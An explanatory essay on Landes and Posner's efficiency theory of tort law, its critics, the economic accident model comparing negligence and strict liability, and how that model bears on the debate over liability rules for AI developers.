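# Landes and Posner's efficiency theory of tort law and its use in the AI liability debate

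## What did Landes and Posner claim about tort law, and how well does the claim hold?

The efficiency theory of tort law is an attempt to explain, in economic terms, the rules that make one person pay for injuring another. Its best-known statement is *The Economic Structure of Tort Law* (1987), in which Landes, an economist, and Posner, a federal appeals judge, proposed that those rules, on the whole, lead injurers and victims to invest the right amount in safety. Legal scholars have disputed the proposal ever since. The accident model behind it is also used in arguments about who should pay when an AI system causes harm.

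A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can claim compensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* (2003) describes a tort suit as a way for the victim to seek a remedy from the person who did the injury. Liability for accidents is ordinarily based on negligence, which means the injurer pays only if he failed to take reasonable care. A careful driver who skids on ice into a parked van therefore owes its owner nothing. Under strict liability, the injurer pays even if he took reasonable care, so a tiger's keeper is liable for a mauling however good the cage was. Products liability covers the makers and sellers of defective goods. In the United States, it moved from negligence towards strict liability during the twentieth century, so an injured customer has to prove that the product was defective but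 not that the manufacturer was careless.

Judges built up most of these rules case by case, first in England and then in the countries that inherited its legal system. Lawyers call the result the common law, and Landes and Posner set out to explain the part of it that deals with torts.

### The thesis and the method

Landes and Posner claim that tort law looks as if the judges who made it "were trying to promote efficient resource allocation" (quoted in Carstensen 1988, *Explaining Tort Law*). The claim concerns the pattern of outcomes, so it can hold even if no judge ever thought about economics.

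"Efficient" has a technical meaning here, which comes from the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change is Kaldor-Hicks efficient if the winners gain more in money terms than the losers lose, whether or not the winners compensate the losers. A rule that saves a railway $100 and costs the farmers along the line $60 passes the test even if the farmers receive nothing. Economists also have a stricter standard, the Pareto test, which rules out any change that leaves even one person worse off, but hardly any legal rule could meet it. Posner's version of the goal is called wealth maximisation. Because it measures gains and losses in money, a dollar counts the same whether a poor farmer loses it or a rich railway gains it.

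*The Economic Structure of Tort Law* covers negligence and strict liability, the detailed doctrines of accident law, intentional torts such as battery, accidents with several wrongdoers, causation, catastrophic injuries and products liability. Much of the book revises work that Landes and Posner had already published. The first chapter shares its title with one of their earlier articles, "The Positive Economic Theory of Tort Law" (1981).

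Landes and Posner apply much the same method to each doctrine. They model the costs that each party faces, work out which rule would minimise the sum of accident costs and prevention costs, and compare that rule with what courts have done. The two match closely for negligence, since one influential judicial test, the Hand formula, already treats an omitted precaution as negligent if it would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Strict liability needs more argument. In one example, which Carstensen reproduces, a vicious dog is worth $100 to its owner. Even after the owner spends $10 on sensible precautions, the dog will do $25 of expected damage to a neighbour whose income is $100, so the two people together have $165. A tamer dog would be worth only $85 to the owner but would cause no damage and need no precautions, which brings the total to $185.

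Under a negligence rule, an owner who takes due care owes nothing for the bites. He keeps the vicious dog because it is worth $90 to him and the substitute only $85. Under strict liability he must also pay $25 for the bites, which reduces the value of keeping the dog to $65, so he switches. If the substitute were worth only $50 to him, he would keep the vicious dog and pay for the bites. That would also be efficient, because switching would cut the total to $150. Courts do hold owners of dogs known to be vicious strictly liable, which Landes and Posner count as support for their theory.

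### Why judges would favour efficiency

Landes and Posner's theory needs to explain why judges who are not economists would arrive at the economist's answer. Coleman sets out several possible explanations in *The Structure of Tort Law*, a 1988 review of their book. One is that inefficient rules leave everyone poorer than they need be, so people might replace them over time. Coleman acknowledges a weakness in this explanation, which is that game theorists have shown that bad arrangements can be as stable as good ones when people deal with one another repeatedly. Another explanation is that tort law sets terms where people cannot bargain in advance, as a driver cannot with every pedestrian he might hit. A judge who imposes the terms that rational parties would have agreed to will impose efficient ones. Coleman observes that nobody seriously claims that judges throughout history were consciously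 doing cost-benefit analysis and writing it up in legal language.

Posner's argument rested partly on the limits of a judge's power. Courts that decide accident cases can do little to redistribute wealth, since prices and contracts adjust to whatever rule they set, but they can affect total wealth. The book also relies on the overlap between efficiency and fairness. People tend to think it unjust to injure someone when a cheap precaution would have prevented the injury, and a judge who acts on that feeling will often reach the efficient result without intending to. Carstensen objects that this overlap is too easy to establish. If the "costs" in the model already include society's view of what is right, the just outcome is efficient by definition, and the overlap is not a discovery. If they do not, justice and efficiency must sometimes conflict, and someone has to find out which of the two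 the courts followed.

Landes and Posner describe their theory as positive, meaning that it explains what the law is, whereas a normative theory recommends what the law ought to be. The contrast is clearest with Guido Calabresi, whose *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) was the field's other founding work. According to Hylton (2024), in *Tort Theory and the Restatement, in Retrospect*, Calabresi looked at the tort system as a whole and favoured strict liability for the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost, which would have meant rebuilding tort law. From 1972 onwards, Posner took the existing doctrines as given and tried to explain them.

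Reviewers doubted that Landes and Posner kept explaining tort law separate from endorsing it. Coleman thought they clearly presented efficiency as both an explanation and an ideal, though they gave no systematic defence of the ideal. The publisher's description of the book calls it "an essential prerequisite to sound reform", which also suggests a purpose beyond description. Carstensen suspected a conservative agenda but found evidence against it in their defence of rules that are hard on defendants, such as liability for exposing someone to a risk of future illness before any illness appears. He adds that an author's motives are no reason to reject the analysis.

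### The doctrines that do not fit

Landes and Posner claim that most, but not all, tort doctrines are efficient. The most conspicuous exception is comparative negligence, which reduces a careless victim's damages in proportion to his share of the fault. Most American states adopted some form of it in the twentieth century, replacing the common-law rule of contributory negligence, which barred such a victim from recovering anything. The book contains an algebraic proof that the change does not improve efficiency, because the older rule already gave both sides reason to take care. Contribution among joint wrongdoers, which lets a defendant who has paid the whole judgment recover part of it from the others, does not improve efficiency either. A third exception is workers' compensation, under which employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault.

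These are large exceptions. Legislatures made many of the changes, which helps Landes and Posner somewhat because their thesis is about judges, but courts made some of them too.

Carstensen criticizes Landes and Posner on different grounds, arguing that the first two doctrines may be efficient after all. If proof of the slightest carelessness by the victim defeats the claim, the defendant has a strong incentive to keep searching for evidence and refuse to settle. When the same proof only reduces the damages, the parties settle sooner. A fixed formula for dividing a judgment among several defendants likewise leaves them much less to gain from manoeuvring. Landes and Posner's algebra doesn't capture these effects because it omits the cost of litigation. Yet they include that cost elsewhere to explain why courts generally prefer negligence to strict liability, although both can produce the same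 level of care.

So the list of exceptions depends on what the modeller decides to count and on what the modeller assumes about people's attitude to risk. A risk-neutral person does not mind whether he loses $100 for certain or faces a one in a hundred chance of losing $10,000. Most people prefer the certain loss, which is why they buy insurance, and a rule that spreads losses then has a value that a risk-neutral model leaves out. Coleman shows how this affects the book's account of products liability. One obvious explanation for making manufacturers strictly liable is that they can insure customers through the price of the product. Landes and Posner assume that victims are either risk-neutral or insured some other way. That assumption rules out the insurance explanation and leaves only deterrence, so they conclude that the law is about deterrence. Jack Balkin's 1987 review, *Too Good to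 Be True*, had made a similar objection to the book.

Whether some doctrines count as efficient depends on what the theory assumes. The more freely a theorist can choose assumptions, the less the theory's fit with any particular rule counts as evidence for it. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie* (1910), for example, a ship stayed tied to a dock through a storm and damaged it, and the court made the shipowner pay although he had behaved reasonably. Landes and Posner explain the result by saying that the parties could not easily have bargained. Carstensen, citing Balkin, replies that they did business with each other regularly and could have settled the matter in advance at little cost.

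In the book, Landes and Posner answer complaints about unrealistic assumptions with the usual defence in economics, that a simple model is acceptable if it predicts well. The strength of that defence depends on how seriously they tested the predictions.

### Testing the thesis

Hylton, the theory's most committed recent defender, calls Posner's analysis scientific from the start because it proposed a falsifiable theory and tested it against decided cases. Carstensen admired the ambition but was unimpressed by the tests. He points out that a theory can predict outcomes without explaining them. Places with more storks may have more babies, so someone who believed that storks deliver babies could predict births quite well, but protecting nests would not raise the birth rate. The efficiency theory is of modest interest to lawyers if it only predicts outcomes. To explain why courts decided as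 they did, it has to outperform other explanations, and Landes and Posner tested none, on the grounds that nobody had proposed a rival positive economic theory of tort law.

The privity rule gives the best indication of what a rival theory might have looked like. Under this rule, an injured consumer could sue only the seller he had dealt with, not the manufacturer. American states abandoned it at different dates. Landes and Posner reasoned that the rule made sense when goods were simple and buyers could inspect them, but stopped making sense as products became more complicated. They therefore expected urban, mechanised states to have dropped it first. They regressed the date of change on characteristics of each state in 1920. The variables accounted for roughly half of the variation, and two were statistically significant. More urban states changed sooner, as predicted. States with a larger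 Black population changed later, which Landes and Posner conceded they could not explain.

Carstensen's explanation was that manufacturers were in the cities and many of the people their products injured were not, so a state that kept privity left the losses from accidents with poor and rural victims, who in the South were often Black. On that reading, the courts were protecting a distribution of wealth. He also doubts that rural America was a world of simple tools, since many farms had reapers, threshers and tractors by 1920. He does overstate one result by comparing a delay of 47 years per unit of Black population with a gain of nine months per unit of urbanisation. The units can hardly be the same, since at 47 years per percentage point a state that was one-tenth Black would have waited 470 years. If the figure covers the whole range from no Black residents to only Black residents, ten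 extra percentage points meant a delay of nearly five years. That is still a substantial effect, and the efficiency theory does not explain it. Carstensen's alternative is also a conjecture, fitted to the same data after the fact.

He also returns to the dog example. Even a well-behaved dog bites occasionally and needs some watching. If the tamer dog causes $20 of expected damage and needs $5 of care, combined income with it is $160, which is $5 less than with the vicious one. When the vicious dog falls under strict liability and the tamer one under negligence, the owner still switches to the tamer dog, because he keeps $80 instead of $65 and the neighbour bears the cost of the bites. Strict liability for the vicious dog alone therefore makes things worse. If it covered both dogs, the owner would compare $65 with $60 and keep the vicious one, which is the efficient choice on these figures.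 Whether strict liability for one activity is efficient depends on what people would do instead and on which rule governs the alternative. Courts rarely collect that information, and an example with invented numbers cannot provide it.

His clearest counterexample came from intentional torts. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), a patient had agreed to surgery on one ear, but the surgeon found the other in worse condition and operated on it instead. An efficiency analysis would depend on what a reasonable patient would have wanted. The court held that the operation was a battery because the patient had not consented to it. It seems to have accepted some loss of overall welfare to protect the patient's right to decide.

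Carstensen nonetheless accepts much of the book. He agrees that efficiency is at least a major factor in negligence law, and says Landes and Posner's review of the cases in a standard textbook helped to convince him. He praises their explanation of why courts refuse to hold a wrongdoer responsible for remote consequences, which is that the less likely a harm was to follow from an act, the less liability for it would deter anyone. He also finds persuasive their point that strict liability makes people consider how much of a risky activity to carry out as well as how carefully to do it. He rejects their claim that efficiency alone explains all of tort law, and on this his argument is stronger than theirs. The evidence for their theory is good for negligence, mixed for strict liability, and thin for intentional torts.

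A more modest version of the thesis is more believable than the claim that the common law is optimal. Hylton wrote that legal doctrine is a blunt tool, and that what matters is whether courts have combined negligence, strict liability and other rules in a way that works better than the available alternatives. Dari Mattiacci and Parisi similarly stress in *The Economics of Tort Law* that liability rules cannot give every party perfect incentives at once, so the choice is always among second-best outcomes. The modest version is also harder to refute, because a critic must propose a better set of rules and show that courts could have applied it.

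### Corrective justice

The main rival to the efficiency theory is corrective justice, the view that tort law exists to repair wrongs between two parties. Coleman's case for it begins with a familiar fact that economists tend to overlook, which is that the victim in a tort suit sues the person who injured him. If the aim were to reduce accidents, courts would look beyond those two for whoever is best placed to prevent them. When one car hits another, that may be a manufacturer whose car had no defect. An ordinary tort suit instead concerns what the defendant has already done to the plaintiff.

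Coleman fairly states the economists' replies. Economists argue that victims sue because they can collect damages, and that without these suits nobody would enforce the rules. Injurers must face liability or they will stop taking care. Searching the whole population for someone better placed to prevent each accident would cost too much. Economists can add that the law does allow claims against more defendants when the search becomes cheaper. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), for instance, the California Supreme Court let a plaintiff who could not identify the maker of the drug that had harmed her recover from manufacturers in proportion to their market shares.

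Coleman concedes that this is an explanation, but he objects that it makes the tie between victim and injurer a matter of convenience. The state could pay other people to bring the suits, and people can learn from the result of a case without being a party to it. In corrective justice, the tie is part of the claim itself, because the victim is owed repair for what the injurer did. Coleman's 1988 version of the principle requires annulling wrongful gains and losses even when the wrong happens to make society more equal, so a rich man still has a claim if a poor driver recklessly wrecks his car.

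Coleman acknowledges a gap in this version. It establishes that the victim deserves compensation, but not that the injurer must pay it, and a public fund might do as well. He defends the rule that the injurer pays partly on grounds of administrative convenience, which is close to what the economist had offered. His later statement of the principle, which *Explanation, Human Nature, and Tort Theory* quotes, places a duty of repair on those responsible for the wrongful loss. That closes the gap, but it builds into the principle the feature that the principle was supposed to explain.

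Hylton also objects that moral theorists of tort each propose a different theory. Richard Epstein started from personal autonomy and concluded that liability is fundamentally strict, while Charles Fried drew on Kant and Rawls and arrived at negligence. Economic analysts, by contrast, build on one another's models. This describes the two literatures fairly, but disagreement among moral theorists does not show that courts decided as they did because of efficiency. Efficiency theory is also strongest on how much care the law demands, while corrective justice is strongest on who may sue whom.

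### From past cases to new rules

Coleman distinguishes a modest normative claim from an ambitious one. The modest claim is that the law ought to adopt a particular rule if the goal is efficiency. The ambitious claim omits that condition. Steven Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, also from 1987 and built on much the same kind of model, mostly keeps to the modest claim and says little about whether past cases conform to the model. An economic argument for a legislature to adopt a particular AI liability rule needs at least the modest claim, which the history of the common law does not establish.

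Under the theory, the efficient rule changes with the facts. Landes and Posner thought privity was efficient for the simple goods of the nineteenth century and inefficient for the complicated ones of the twentieth. Even if courts found the efficient rule for railways and dogs, that would not show which rule is efficient for software that its developers cannot fully predict. The analysis also assumes, as Carstensen notes, that liability rules and technological change do not affect each other, which is a strong assumption for AI. Posner expected efficiency from judges because they have little power to redistribute, but legislatures can tax, subsidise and set up compensation funds. The thesis applies even less well in Europe, because it describes judge-made law in the English tradition, while continental legal systems rest on detailed civil codes, as a later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia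 of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* explains.

Hylton gives past rules somewhat more weight. He thinks rules that emerged from many contested cases usually have a sound basis, and that a reformer should find out what it is before replacing them. This is sensible advice about old rules, but AI has no comparable stock of decisions to defer to. A lawmaker who keeps negligence or moves to strict liability for AI therefore has to argue from the costs of AI accidents.

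Conversely, even if all the judges who shaped negligence law had cared only about justice between the parties, one rule could still reduce the combined cost of AI accidents and their prevention more than another.

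## How does the model choose between negligence and strict liability?

The standard economic model of accidents compares liability rules by the total cost that each one leads to. Dari Mattiacci and Parisi trace its mathematical form to a 1973 article by John Brown. The model has an injurer and a victim who cannot bargain beforehand, and either of them can spend money on precautions. Let x be the injurer's care and y the victim's, and let B(x) and V(y) be what that care costs them. An accident happens with probability p(x, y), which falls as either of them takes more care, and it causes harm D. The efficient levels of care minimise

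B(x) + V(y) + p(x, y)D

The last term is the expected harm, so a one in ten chance of losing $50,000 counts as $5,000. If the injurer takes slightly more care, his costs rise and the expected harm falls. Extra care is worth its cost up to the point where the two changes are equal:

B′(x) = −pₓ(x, y)D

Here B′(x) is the cost of a little more care and pₓ is the resulting change in the probability of an accident. This condition is the marginal form of the Hand formula, and it also holds for the victim, with V and y in place of B and x.

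### The Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand stated the formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a Second Circuit decision. In January 1944, a barge carrying flour broke loose from a Manhattan pier after men from a tug readjusted its mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon, so nobody noticed the leak and the barge sank.

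The best-known test of an injurer's negligence comes from a ruling on a victim's care of its own property. Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss for leaving it unattended. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the injury it would then cause (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omitted a precaution was liable if B was less than P times L. Hand put no numbers into the formula. He pointed to the crowded wartime harbour and the short January days, conceded that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", and held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. The owner therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

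Precautions seldom remove a risk completely, so Weil, in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* (South Carolina Law Review), reads P as how much the precaution reduces the probability of injury. This turns Hand's inequality into the marginal condition above.

### How much care

Suppose a company deploys an AI system that could harm strangers, who can do nothing to protect themselves. All amounts are in thousands of dollars, and each accident causes 100 in harm.

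| Testing | Cost of testing | Accident risk | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20% | 20 | 20 |
| Standard | 5 | 8% | 8 | 13 |
| Thorough | 12 | 5% | 5 | 17 |

Standard testing is efficient because it costs 5 and prevents 12 of expected harm, while moving to thorough testing costs another 7 and prevents only 3 more. A court has to compare the options one step at a time. If it compared thorough testing with no testing, it would find that spending 12 prevents 15, and would wrongly conclude that the company should have tested thoroughly.

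Both liability rules lead the company to choose standard testing. Under strict liability it pays for both testing and accidents, so it bears the total in the last column of the table, which is lowest with standard testing, at 13. Under negligence, if the court treats standard testing as due care, the company bears 20 without testing, 5 with standard testing and 12 with thorough testing, so it chooses standard testing. The remaining 8 of expected harm then falls on the strangers, whereas under strict liability the company bears it.

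### How much activity

The company also decides how many deployments to make. Economists call this number its activity level, as distinct from the care it takes with each deployment. Suppose it can make four deployments, worth 30, 18, 9 and 6 to it before the cost of testing.

| Deployment | Value to the company | Its gain under negligence | Its gain under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 25 | 17 |
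| Second | 18 | 13 | 5 |
| Third | 9 | 4 | −4 |
| Fourth | 6 | 1 | −7 |

Under negligence, the company pays only for testing, so it makes all four deployments because each is profitable. Each deployment also exposes strangers to 8 of expected harm. With that harm included, the third and fourth deployments each produce a net social loss, and the net social gain from all four is 11. Under strict liability, the company pays for both testing and expected harm, a total of 13 per deployment, so it stops after two and the net social gain is 22.

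Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, proved the general result that when only injurers can affect the risk, strict liability is efficient and negligence leads to too much activity, even if courts judge care perfectly. The result also holds for businesses that endanger strangers while serving customers. Under negligence, careful taxi drivers owe nothing for accidents, so their fares leave out the cost of accidents and passengers take too many rides. Shavell credited the core reasoning to Posner's textbook *Economic Analysis of Law*.

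In principle, courts could treat an unnecessary deployment as negligent in itself. Shavell thought courts generally avoid such judgements because they would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, or how much an industry ought to produce. That takes much more information than deciding whether someone drove carefully.

A court could partly compensate by demanding more care than is efficient. If it required thorough testing in the example, the company would comply, because that would cost it 12, while doing standard testing and paying for accidents would cost it 13. At 12 each, the company would make only the first two deployments. Each costs society 17, so the net gain is 14, which is better than 11 but well short of 22.

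The same problem arises with anything else that courts leave out of their definition of due care. Shavell's examples include research into safety technology. Under negligence, a company that already meets the standard gains nothing from inventing a test that catches more faults, whereas the invention would reduce the damages it pays under strict liability.

Negligence can also lead to too little activity. Weil reproduces an example from David Gilo and Ehud Guttel, in which a factory can stop its pollution from harming anyone by raising its smokestack for $120. At low output it earns $1,000 and does $110 of harm, so the Hand formula does not require the taller smokestack. At high output it earns $1,100 and does $130 of harm, so the formula does require it. The factory keeps output low, because it would have only $980 left after paying for the smokestack. High output with the taller smokestack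 would be better overall, since low output is worth only $890 after subtracting the harm. This happens because the precaution costs the same at any scale. Testing an AI model may be similar, if the developer tests it once however many people use it.

### Victims, claims and the cost of deciding fault

Strict liability looks less attractive when victims can also affect the risk. A pedestrian who expects full compensation has less financial reason to look before crossing. The usual solution is to add a contributory negligence defence, which gives both sides a reason to take efficient care under strict liability. A negligence rule also gives both sides a reason to take efficient care, because a pedestrian who expects drivers to be careful also expects to bear his own losses.

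The defence of contributory negligence does not limit how much careful victims expose themselves to risk. Dari Mattiacci and Parisi explain this through the "residual bearer", the party who bears the loss when everyone has taken due care. Only that party has a reason to choose the right level of activity. Under negligence, the pedestrian bears this loss, so drivers drive too much. Strict liability with the defence shifts it to the driver, so pedestrians walk too much.

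Shavell proved that no liability rule based on care and harm can solve both problems, because drivers and pedestrians would each have to bear the whole loss to drive and walk the right amount. A tax alongside negligence could solve both. If the AI company paid the state 8 for each deployment, it would stop after two, while the strangers would still bear their own losses and have reason to avoid them. Without such a tax, the better rule depends on whether limiting the injurer's activity or the victim's matters more.

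Victims who are also customers can respond to risk by changing what they buy. In Shavell's example of food poisoning, a careful restaurant under negligence does not include the remaining risk in its prices, but diners who know about that risk weigh it along with the price and eat out the right amount. If they underestimate it, they eat out too often, and only strict liability corrects the price. An AI company's paying users may be similar to the diners, but people who never chose to use the system are not.

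Landes and Posner's main argument for negligence, as Carstensen reports it, is that it produces fewer claims. Every accident leads to a claim under strict liability, whereas under a negligence rule that works perfectly, injurers take due care and nobody has a valid claim. If the AI company had only its two most valuable deployments to consider, both rules would lead to the same testing and the same gain of 22, and strict liability would only add the cost of handling claims. With all four deployments available, strict liability is better by 11. The two deployments the company makes under strict liability cause 0.16 accidents on average, so each claim would have to cost about 69 to handle, more than two-thirds of the harm from an accident, before that advantage disappeared.

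Carstensen objected that this argument covers the number of claims but leaves out the cost of resolving each one. A negligence case involves an open-ended dispute about what the defendant should have done, which gives both sides reasons to hold out. Under strict liability there is less to argue about, and if courts also calculated damages by formula, many cases would settle quickly, so a larger number of claims could cost less in total. Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, concluded that theory alone cannot show which rule has the lower total cost. Under strict liability, courts may not have to examine the injurer's care, but they may still have to examine the victim's, and easier recovery probably brings more lawsuits. The evidence needed to compare the totals is often missing.

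### Abnormally dangerous activities

Landes and Posner therefore expect negligence to be the general rule, with strict liability reserved for cases where controlling the amount or type of activity matters most. Shavell explained the law's exceptions, such as wild animals and "ultrahazardous" activities, in much the same way. Keeping a tiger or blasting rock is distinctive enough for the law to single out and dangerous enough to be worth limiting. The people at risk are usually going about their ordinary lives, and making them do less of that would achieve little.

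Posner applied this reasoning as a judge in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990). A tank car had leaked four thousand gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, in a rail yard near Chicago. The railway that owned the yard faced a clean-up bill of nearly $1 million and sued the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical. To decide whether the shipment was abnormally dangerous, the court used the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. The edition it used listed six factors: the likelihood of harm, its severity, whether reasonable care could remove the risk, how common the activity was, whether it suited its location, and its value to the community.

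Posner interpreted the factors as a way to identify accidents that care cannot prevent but a change of activity can. His model case was *Guille v. Swan* (1822), in which a balloonist came down in a New York vegetable garden and a crowd trampled the crops. Ballooning was too primitive for care to prevent such accidents, but the balloonist could have flown somewhere less crowded. Posner concluded that negligence was adequate for the tank car, however, because someone had been careless with it and proper maintenance would have made a leak very unlikely. Sending chemicals around Chicago might also have meant longer journeys on worse track.

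Sykes agreed with the result but criticised the reasoning. A large risk that remains after everyone has taken due care makes the choice of rule matter more, but it does not show who should bear the loss. Strict liability would reduce the incentive for people to live farther from the rail yard. The balloon case is easier because the risk of damage from balloons would not lead gardeners to plant fewer vegetables. Sykes also saw little use for the location factor, since a court that can tell an activity is in the wrong place can find it negligent.

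The requirement that the activity be uncommon is harder still to defend within the model. Posner suggested that a very common activity is unlikely to be both highly dangerous and beyond the control of ordinary care. He also saw no reason to presume that an uncommon one is highly valuable. Sykes replied that reservoirs and blasting are uncommon and can be extremely valuable. Shavell (2024) argues that courts should drop the requirement, which he thinks was invented in the first Restatement. In the model, the sum of care costs and expected harm does not depend on how many other people engage in the activity. As a dangerous technology spreads, its total harm grows, but the requirement could remove it from strict liability because it has become common.

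Collisions between cars provide a better argument for negligence. If each driver had to compensate the other regardless of fault, the careful driver could end up paying most of the loss, so courts would still need to ask who had been careless. But this argument depends on both parties creating the risk, and many common activities endanger people who take no part in them.

### What courts would have to know

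A negligence court has to work out how much care was efficient. Mario Rizzo's article "Law Amid Flux" (1980) argued that this is impossible in a changing world. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarizes his reasons as uncertain technological change, ambiguity about what people could have foreseen, and the lack of any objective measure of social cost. Rizzo preferred strict liability because it would leave courts with fewer and simpler questions, making outcomes easier to predict and cases easier to settle.

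Technological change can leave a negligence standard out of date. Suppose the cost of thorough testing in the example falls from 12 to 7. Its total cost becomes 12, which makes it the efficient choice. If courts still treat standard testing as due care, the company will keep spending 5 on standard testing instead of 7 on thorough testing. Under strict liability it would switch at once, because thorough testing's total cost of 12 is less than standard testing's 13.

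The company would test thoroughly only if it knew that doing so reduces the risk from 8% to 5%. If nobody knows the risks, strict liability cannot guarantee efficient care either, but it gives the company, which is often best placed to learn about them, a reason to find out. Courts would still have to establish what caused the harm, and a contributory negligence defence would require them to judge the victim's care with the same limited information. Rizzo's argument supports strict liability as a source of legal certainty, but it cannot show that strict liability minimises total cost, since he denied that anyone can measure that total.

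Weil criticises the Hand formula on its own economic terms. Besides the activity problem, he considers the choice between safer and riskier ways of doing the same thing, such as driving a compact car or an SUV. Courts do not treat driving an SUV as negligent in itself, so under a negligence rule they can influence the choice only by requiring more care from SUV drivers. How well this works depends on how quickly care reduces risk.

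In one of Weil's calculations, every extra $100 of precaution cuts the remaining probability of injury by 1%. Once the possible injury exceeds $10,000, the riskier option requires more precaution but leaves others with the same $10,000 of expected harm, so the driver's choice is not distorted. In another calculation, each successive precaution cuts the remaining probability by a smaller percentage. Each extra $100 of required precaution then comes with about $200 more expected harm to others, and the person who picks the riskier option bears less than a third of the extra cost. Posner had recognised a version of this problem. He did not expect courts to compare the safety of railways and canals, although making railways liable could shift traffic to canals if canals were the better choice overall.

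Weil also argues that even unbiased mistakes by courts distort care. Injurers may take excessive precautions when mistakes are small, to reduce the chance of being found negligent, and too few when mistakes are large. In his example, a $900 precaution cuts the risk of a $100,000 injury by one percentage point, preventing $1,000 of expected harm. An injurer will take it only if he expects courts to hold him liable for omitting it more than 90% of the time. This is a close case, however, and omitting the precaution costs society only $100. In the AI example, an untested deployment exposes the company to 20 of expected damages, while standard testing costs 5. If courts never penalise a company that has done standard testing, the company will test as long as it expects them to catch an untested deployment more than a quarter of the time.

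Strict liability avoids court errors about the injurer's care but is more sensitive to errors in damages. As Sykes notes, the two rules produce the same care only if damages equal the harm. Suppose courts awarded 40 per accident instead of 100. Under strict liability, the company's expected costs would be 8 without testing and 8.2 with standard testing, so it would stop testing. Under negligence, it would still test, because testing costs 5 and avoids 8 in expected damages. A company that cannot afford full damages has the same distorted incentive.

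Weil would keep negligence, rather than strict liability, for harm between parties to a voluntary transaction, such as a business and its customers. When a stranger is hurt and neither side was careless, he would divide the loss according to how far each side's choices contributed to the risk and how easily each could have reduced it. This would give both sides some reason to limit their activity. It would also require courts to compare, for example, a driver's reasons for driving with a pedestrian's reasons for walking, which is close to the judgement that Shavell and Posner thought courts were poorly equipped to make.

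## Does the theory favour strict liability for AI developers?

Weil would keep negligence for accidents between a business and its customers, but he wants strict liability for companies that develop the most advanced AI models. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares these developers to people who blast rock or keep tigers. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School defends negligence as the main rule. He focuses on foundation models, which developers train on very broad data and people can use for many purposes.

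Neither argument depends on Landes and Posner's claim about past judges. Weil relies on the shared accident model's distinction between care and activity. Ramakrishnan cites Shavell on activity levels and insolvency, and Hylton on external benefits. He thinks justice between the two parties is central to tort doctrine, which puts him closer to Coleman than to Landes and Posner. He still argues from social costs and benefits, partly because preventing harm on the scale of a biological catastrophe may matter more than fairness between two litigants.

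### Can releasing a model be negligent?

In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript, Weil argues that negligence courts examine precautions but not the decision to undertake a dangerous activity. Some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", in words that Ramakrishnan quotes. A court cannot name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented such failures, so Weil concludes that the victims have no negligence claim.

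Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a case about a diet drug, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if a ground cannot be used for cricket without substantial risk, nobody should play there. Ramakrishnan expects juries to have little sympathy for a developer who released a dangerous model and then argued that nobody could have controlled it. He found no AI developer that had tried this defence. When the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after using ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, the company instead answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable precautions.

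These cases show that courts can find a release negligent, but that this is hard to prove. The Pennsylvania test covers drugs that nobody should take, and the cricket club won because the risk was so small. American judges may also refuse to hear a claim that merely making a product was negligent.

In the accident model, "activity" means whatever courts leave out when they define due care, so the model cannot settle whether releasing an AI system counts as care or activity, though it can show what follows from each answer. In the earlier example, the company's third deployment is worth $9,000 to it and costs $13,000 in testing and expected harm. A court that knew both figures could call the deployment negligent, but a court looking only for products that nobody should use would probably miss the $4,000 loss. The model therefore supports Ramakrishnan where a release is plainly too dangerous,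 and Weil where the developer releases somewhat too much.

Weil also argues that victims will struggle to prove causation. Suppose a developer carelessly skipped a safety test. The victim must show that the test would have prevented the injury, which is hard when nobody can trace how the model reached its output. Ramakrishnan answers that courts have often relaxed this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Calabresi, by then a federal judge, ruled that if an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happened, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Good evidence of carelessness can therefore help a victim prove causation, even if strict liability would not require proof of carelessness.

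For clear malfunctions, such as a chatbot that encourages a user to kill himself, Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer negligence from the model's behaviour alone. This would bring negligence close to strict liability in the cases where strict liability is most attractive.

### Benefits to other people

Ramakrishnan's main economic objection is that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its model causes, although the developer receives only part of the benefit. A model might teach a beginner to program so well that he later breaks into a cryptocurrency wallet. Most people it teaches will never do this, and many will produce things that help others. Economists call these gains external benefits because they go to people who do not pay the developer for them.

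External benefits can reverse the result of the four-deployment example. Suppose outsiders gain 6 from the third deployment and 8 from the fourth.

| Deployment | Value to the company | Benefit to outsiders | Testing and expected harm | Net social gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 0 | 13 | 17 |
| Second | 18 | 0 | 13 | 5 |
| Third | 9 | 6 | 13 | 2 |
| Fourth | 6 | 8 | 13 | 1 |

All four deployments are now worth making, for a total gain of 25. The company still makes all four under negligence, but under strict liability it still stops after two, for a gain of 22, because it does not receive the benefits that go to outsiders.

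Negligence is better in this example only because outsiders gain 14 from the last two deployments. Without those gains, strict liability was better by 11, so it would still be better if outsiders gained less than 11. Nobody has comparable figures for real AI systems.

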